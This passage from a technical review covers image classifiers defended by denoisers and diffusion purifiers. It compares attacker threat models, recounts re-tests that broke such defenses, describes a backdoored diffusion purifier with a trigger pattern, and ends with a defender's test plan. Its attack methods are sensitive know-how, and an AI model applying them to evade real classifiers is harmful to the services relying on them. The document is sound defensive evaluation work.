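| Partly informed | s(D(x + δ)) | A hidden classifier behind a public denoiser |
| Fully informed | f(D(x + δ)) | A public classifier behind a public denoiser |

Papers call an attacker who doesn't know about the denoiser "grey-box", "oblivious" or "preprocessor-blind". *Purify++* (2023) points out that such an attacker uses a transfer attack, computed on the classifier alone and then tried on the classifier with its purifier.

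The partly informed attacker best matches an API-only deployment, where the classifier's weights are secret but the denoiser is often a model that anyone can download. The usual unaware test reverses this by giving the attacker the classifier's weights but not the denoiser. If the provider sells its service to anyone, attackers can also buy the same access as the defender and query the classifier without the denoiser. If the service turns out to run an open-weight model, they may be fully informed.

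### How the guided denoiser fell

Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser was broken within a few months. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the released code and weights with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that improves a perturbation in small steps. Their only change to the method was to compute gradients through the denoiser and the classifier together. With a perturbation budget of 4/255 on ImageNet, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen label every time. A ResNet behind a guided denoiser had kept about 76% accuracy against attackers who had the same budget but did not know about the denoiser.

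The attack was easy because the guided denoiser is an ordinary network with no randomness, so an attacker can calculate its exact gradients with little computation. The result also affects how to interpret the guided denoiser's high retained gains in the swap test. If informed attackers reduce accuracy to 0% with both the transferred and the fitted version, the fitted version has no gain for the transferred one to retain.

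Liao and colleagues claimed security only against attackers unaware of the defence. Athalye and Carlini reply that such security "is not useful", because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. They add that an attacker without access to the system may still know which kind of defence it uses and lack only the exact parameters. In earlier work, Carlini had helped define the unaware attacker as an extremely weak opponent that some defences still could not stop.

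### Re-tests of diffusion purifiers

Diffusion purifiers are harder to attack. They run a large network many times in a row, so computing a gradient through the whole process takes a lot of memory. They also add random noise, so a perturbation that works on one run may fail on the next.

Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem in 2022 by reconstructing the gradients with a numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that the solver's errors were weakening the attack. They computed gradients directly through a shortened purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, and averaged them over 20 random runs. DiffPure's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 74.38% with the solver's gradients and 46.84% with the direct ones.

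Other papers confirmed the drop. *DiffAttack* (2023) and *ADBM* (Li and colleagues) reached similar scores with different attacks. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) used DiffHammer, a newer attack that concentrates on the random runs in which the purifier is most vulnerable. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 against fully informed attackers with a budget of 8/255, which is usual for this benchmark.

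| Test | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | Wide-ResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| *DiffAttack*, 2023 | 46.88% | 45.31% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | not reported | 45.83% |
| Collaert and colleagues, 2025 | 40.64% | not reported |

Most of the fall in the score came within a year of the original paper. Li and colleagues found that more steps and more averaging no longer helped their attack, which suggested that the score had stopped falling. But DiffHammer still lowered it to about 6 points below the 2023 results for the smaller network.

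The choice of attack explains much of the early optimism. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost 17 points more than under PGD with averaged gradients. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also questions AutoAttack's reliability for testing these defenses. Using exact gradients, it found that DiffPure and a related purifier, GDMP, were less robust than their developers had reported.

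DISCO did worst, with accuracy falling from 47.18% under an attack with approximate gradients to 0% under one with direct gradients. DiffPure keeps some robustness against informed attackers, which reverses the two methods' ranking from the dataset transfers. MAEP's transfer results also come from attackers unaware of the denoiser, so they aren't evidence that it would do better against informed ones.

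### The same purifier under both kinds of attack

FlowPure shows how far the two kinds of score can diverge. During training, it blends an attacked image x_a with the clean image x,

x_t = (1 − t) · x_a + t · x

and the network learns to predict the direction x − x_a from the blend. To purify an image, it follows the predicted direction in small steps. A second version trains on Gaussian noise instead of attacked images and adds fresh noise at every step.

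Collaert and colleagues tested both versions and several older purifiers in front of the same Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. In the last column, an image counts as safe only if the system labels it correctly in all ten submissions.

| Purifier | Clean images | Unaware (PGD) | Fully informed (DiffHammer) | Fully informed, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.81% | 0.04% | not tested | not tested |
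| FlowPure, trained on PGD attacks | 96.00% | 92.23% | 1.17% | 1.17% |
| FlowPure, trained on Gaussian noise | 89.60% | 88.81% | 43.12% | 21.87% |
| DiffPure | 89.99% | 89.10% | 40.64% | 17.70% |
| GDMP | 92.41% | 91.48% | 33.78% | 14.90% |
| ADBM | 91.93% | 89.08% | 32.35% | 13.15% |

The attack-trained FlowPure is the best purifier in the table on clean images and against attackers who don't know about the purifier, but the worst against attackers who do, so a defender who ran only the first two tests would have picked it.

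In the table, ADBM is 8 points worse than DiffPure under DiffHammer, although Li and colleagues had found it better, mostly because it was fitted to a classifier. The two groups used different settings, so this doesn't prove that fitting is useless, but the benefit of fitting may depend on the attack used to measure it.

Average accuracy overstates how much randomness helps, because an attacker who can resubmit an image needs to succeed only once. Some of the loss in the last column would occur even without an attack, since DiffPure labels only 73.69% of clean images correctly all ten times.

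*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) avoids this randomness by always returning the same output for the same input. It adds noise to an image, measures how badly a generative model reconstructs it, and searches nearby for an image with a lower error. The search favors images whose neighbors also have low error, and it stays within a chosen l2 distance of the original image, called the purification radius. The informed attacker in the test knows everything, including the seed of the random number generator.

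| Purification radius | Clean images | Unaware | Fully informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% |

Testing against attackers who don't know about the denoiser again leads to the wrong choice. Radius 2 ranks first in that test, but it is the weakest by 21 points against an informed attacker.

PurSAMERE's 69.08% is probably too high. Hoang and colleagues computed the attack as though the purifier left the image unchanged, a shortcut known as BPDA. In Collaert and colleagues' tests, DiffPure scored 71.74% under the same shortcut but 40.64% under DiffHammer, a stronger attack. PurSAMERE is a different kind of purifier and might lose less, but finding out would require running the stronger attack on it. Its classifier was also trained on purified images, so the result doesn't carry over to a frozen classifier.

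### A test that skips the purifier

Some recent work still tests denoisers against attackers who don't know about them. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about stripping protective perturbations from artwork and photographs, but an appendix applies its purifier, EditorClean, to ImageNet classification. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a bare ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255, then passed the resulting images through each purifier. Accuracy was 65.6% with EditorClean and 63.2% with DiffPure.

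*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) reports 44.23% under AutoAttack on ImageNet with the same budget as a new record. The scores above look like records too, but the difference comes from the test. DiffPure scored about 20 points lower when Nie and colleagues attacked through the whole system than it did in the appendix.

Zhao and colleagues say their test is non-adaptive, and it answers their question, which is whether the purifier removes perturbations made without accounting for it. A reader who sees only the table could easily miss that the test is non-adaptive, but can infer it by comparing the results with the clean accuracies. DiffPure scored 64.4% without any attack and only 1.2 points less under attack. When a strong attack lowers accuracy so little, its perturbation was probably disrupted before it reached the classifier.

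### Does a hidden classifier protect the system?

Collaert and colleagues argue that research should focus on attackers who don't know about the purifier, because real attackers rarely have full access and query attacks may need more queries than they can practically make. A defender of an API-only classifier could make a similar case, because nobody can compute exact gradients through the system without the classifier's weights.

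In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested attacks computed on a ResNet-50 against three undefended classifiers with other architectures. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, plain PGD fooled them on 2.8% of images on average, and the best attack designed for transfer fooled them on 14.3%.

At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the protection mostly disappears. The best transfer attack succeeded on 71.9% of images. Plain PGD reached 78.5% when Wang and colleagues computed it on an adversarially trained transformer instead of an ordinary ResNet. The attacks at this budget on hosted multimodal models, with open encoders as stand-ins, are consistent with these results.

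None of these classifiers had a purifier in front of it, and it isn't obvious in which direction one would change the result. A purifier removes part of any perturbation that the attacker didn't design to survive it. But the perturbations that do survive may be less specific to one classifier, much as those from the adversarially trained transformer were.

An attacker may need only query access to the system. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses only the scores a model returns. An attacker can also copy the defended system, and in Nayak and colleagues' tests, better copies produced stronger attacks. Attacking one valuable image takes far fewer queries than training a denoiser, so a query limit that rules out training may still allow an attack. Limiting queries and returning labels without scores make both kinds of attack harder.

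Keeping the classifier secret therefore helps, mainly against small perturbations. But nobody can predict how much it will help a particular service, and one leak or one good copy of the classifier can remove the protection. It makes sense to treat secrecy as an extra and judge the denoiser by how it performs when attackers know the classifier.

### One denoiser as a common target

If many services use the same public denoiser, attackers can study it once and use what they learn against all of them. Wang and colleagues' main experiment comes closest to measuring this risk. It tests whether an attack computed through one purifier defeats others that the attacker has never seen. They computed PGD attacks through a fast diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tried the images on eight other purifiers in front of the same ResNet-50. One of the eight, from Pei, Lyu and colleagues'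 *Divide and Conquer* (2025), adds more noise to the regions that the classifier's internal attention maps highlight. The table gives the share of 500 ImageNet-type images that the system mislabelled, with an attack budget of 4/255.

| Purifier in use | No attack | Attack ignores purifiers | Attack through a mean filter | Attack through the fast diffusion purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 10.6% | 19.4% | 35.8% | 82.2% |
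| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 7.4% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 44.4% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 58.0% |
| Pei and colleagues | 4.4% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 13.2% | 91.2% |

Over all eight purifiers, the average rises from 16% for the attack that ignores purifiers to 79% for the one computed through the fast diffusion purifier. Each attacked image took about 2.3 minutes to compute. Attacks computed through a diffusion purifier also worked on filters and compression, but attacks computed through a simple mean filter had little effect on most of the diffusion purifiers.

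Keeping the purifier private helps little once attackers suspect it exists. Switching at random between several purifiers also helps little if a single image defeats most of them. Testing only against unaware attackers is also harder to justify, since an attacker can raise its success rate against DiffPure from 6% to 64% just by guessing that the system purifies its inputs.

But the experiment varied the purifier and used a single classifier, whose weights the attacker had. Services that share a denoiser have one purifier and many different hidden classifiers, and nobody appears to have measured how well attacks transfer between such services. Attacks at 4/255 transferred weakly between undefended classifiers, which suggests that using different classifiers would still stop many attacks of that size. The results at 16/255 suggest that it would stop far fewer large ones.

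An attacker can also tamper with the shared denoiser itself. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, built a diffusion model that purifies ordinary and attacked images normally but fails to protect images carrying a particular trigger pattern, so the classifier mislabels them. They designed the trigger on stand-in classifiers and needed no access to the target classifier. On images with the trigger, accuracy after purification fell by more than 80% and certified accuracy by more than 40%. A defender who tested the model on clean and attacked images would have noticed almost nothing. Most defenders will download a diffusion model, because training one can take weeks on several GPUs. A tampered copy of a popular model would affect every service that uses it.

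### What a certificate guarantees after full disclosure

Denoised smoothing's guarantee doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. The theorem covers every perturbation shorter than the certified radius, including the one an attacker with all the weights and unlimited computing would choose. A better attack can't shrink that radius, though it can lower a purifier's score. An API-only defender therefore doesn't have to assume that the classifier stays secret.

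The defender only has to keep the random noise for the next prediction secret. If attackers could predict it, they could fit a perturbation to those particular noisy copies of the image, and the confidence bound would fail. Drawing fresh noise after the image arrives is enough to prevent this.

The certificate holds even for a tampered denoiser because the theorem applies to any function. Adding a trigger to a certified image can't change the prediction if the total change is smaller than the certified radius, but most visible triggers will exceed that radius.

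The guarantee holds only within the radius, which is small compared with the budgets in purifier tests. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, a change of 4/255 to every value has an l2 length of about 6.1, roughly twice the largest radius in Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet results. A radius of 0.5 covers a change of only about a third of a brightness level if the attacker spreads it evenly over the whole image. The smoothed system may still resist larger changes, but this can only be tested by attacking it.

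Attackers aren't limited to small pixel changes. *TARO* (2026) reports tests with DiffBreak, which makes broad, smooth changes and limits how different the image looks instead of how far its pixel values move. On 64 CIFAR-10 images, single-pass denoising and a newer version of DiffPure both had 0% accuracy, though with so few images the true accuracy could be as high as 5%. This doesn't contradict any certificate, since the changes were not bounded in l2 distance.

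Even the best result for a frozen ImageNet classifier leaves 29% of images without a correct, certified label at radius 0.5. Larger radii need heavier noise, which lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

### A minimum test plan

A defender with API-only access can't run a fully informed attack on the hidden classifier, but can approximate one using public models. The settings below follow those of Lee and Kim and of Pei and colleagues where they overlap.

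1. Write down what the attacker has: the classifier, the denoiser, the right to send queries, or some combination. Assume that the attacker has any denoiser that is available for download.
2. Fix at least 512 images and the attack budget in advance. At 50% accuracy, 512 images give a margin of error of about 4 points. Report clean accuracy next to every robust score.
3. Run an unaware attack only as a quick check. A purifier that fails it needs no further testing, and one that passes has shown very little.
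4. Run the partly informed attack on the real service. Compute attacks through the actual denoiser with three stand-in classifiers from different families, then submit the results. With ten submissions per image this takes about 15,000 calls, or $15 at $1 per 1,000. Count an image as lost if any of the three attacks succeeds.
5. Run a fully informed attack on the denoiser with a public classifier that resembles the hidden one. Use 200 PGD steps and average each gradient over 20 random runs. Compute gradients directly, or through a shortened purifier if memory runs out, and don't rely on AutoAttack or BPDA alone. Repeat the test three times.
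6. Run a query attack on the complete system with as many queries as a determined customer could afford.
7. For a random purifier, report both the average accuracy and the share of images that survive all ten submissions.
8. If several services share the denoiser, try the attacks made for one on the others. Repeat this with a different denoiser in front of the target. The difference shows how much the shared denoiser helps the attacker, which is the measurement that is still missing.
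9. For denoised smoothing, report certified accuracy at several radii, accuracy on ordinary images and the rate of abstention, and add at least one attack outside l2 distance.
10. Download the denoiser from its original publisher and compare the file's checksum with the published one.

Step 5 takes the most computation, about two million passes through the denoiser and classifier per repetition for 512 images, so a defender with little computing power may have to shorten it. Step 4 is worth keeping in any case because it tests the real service against its most likely attacker.
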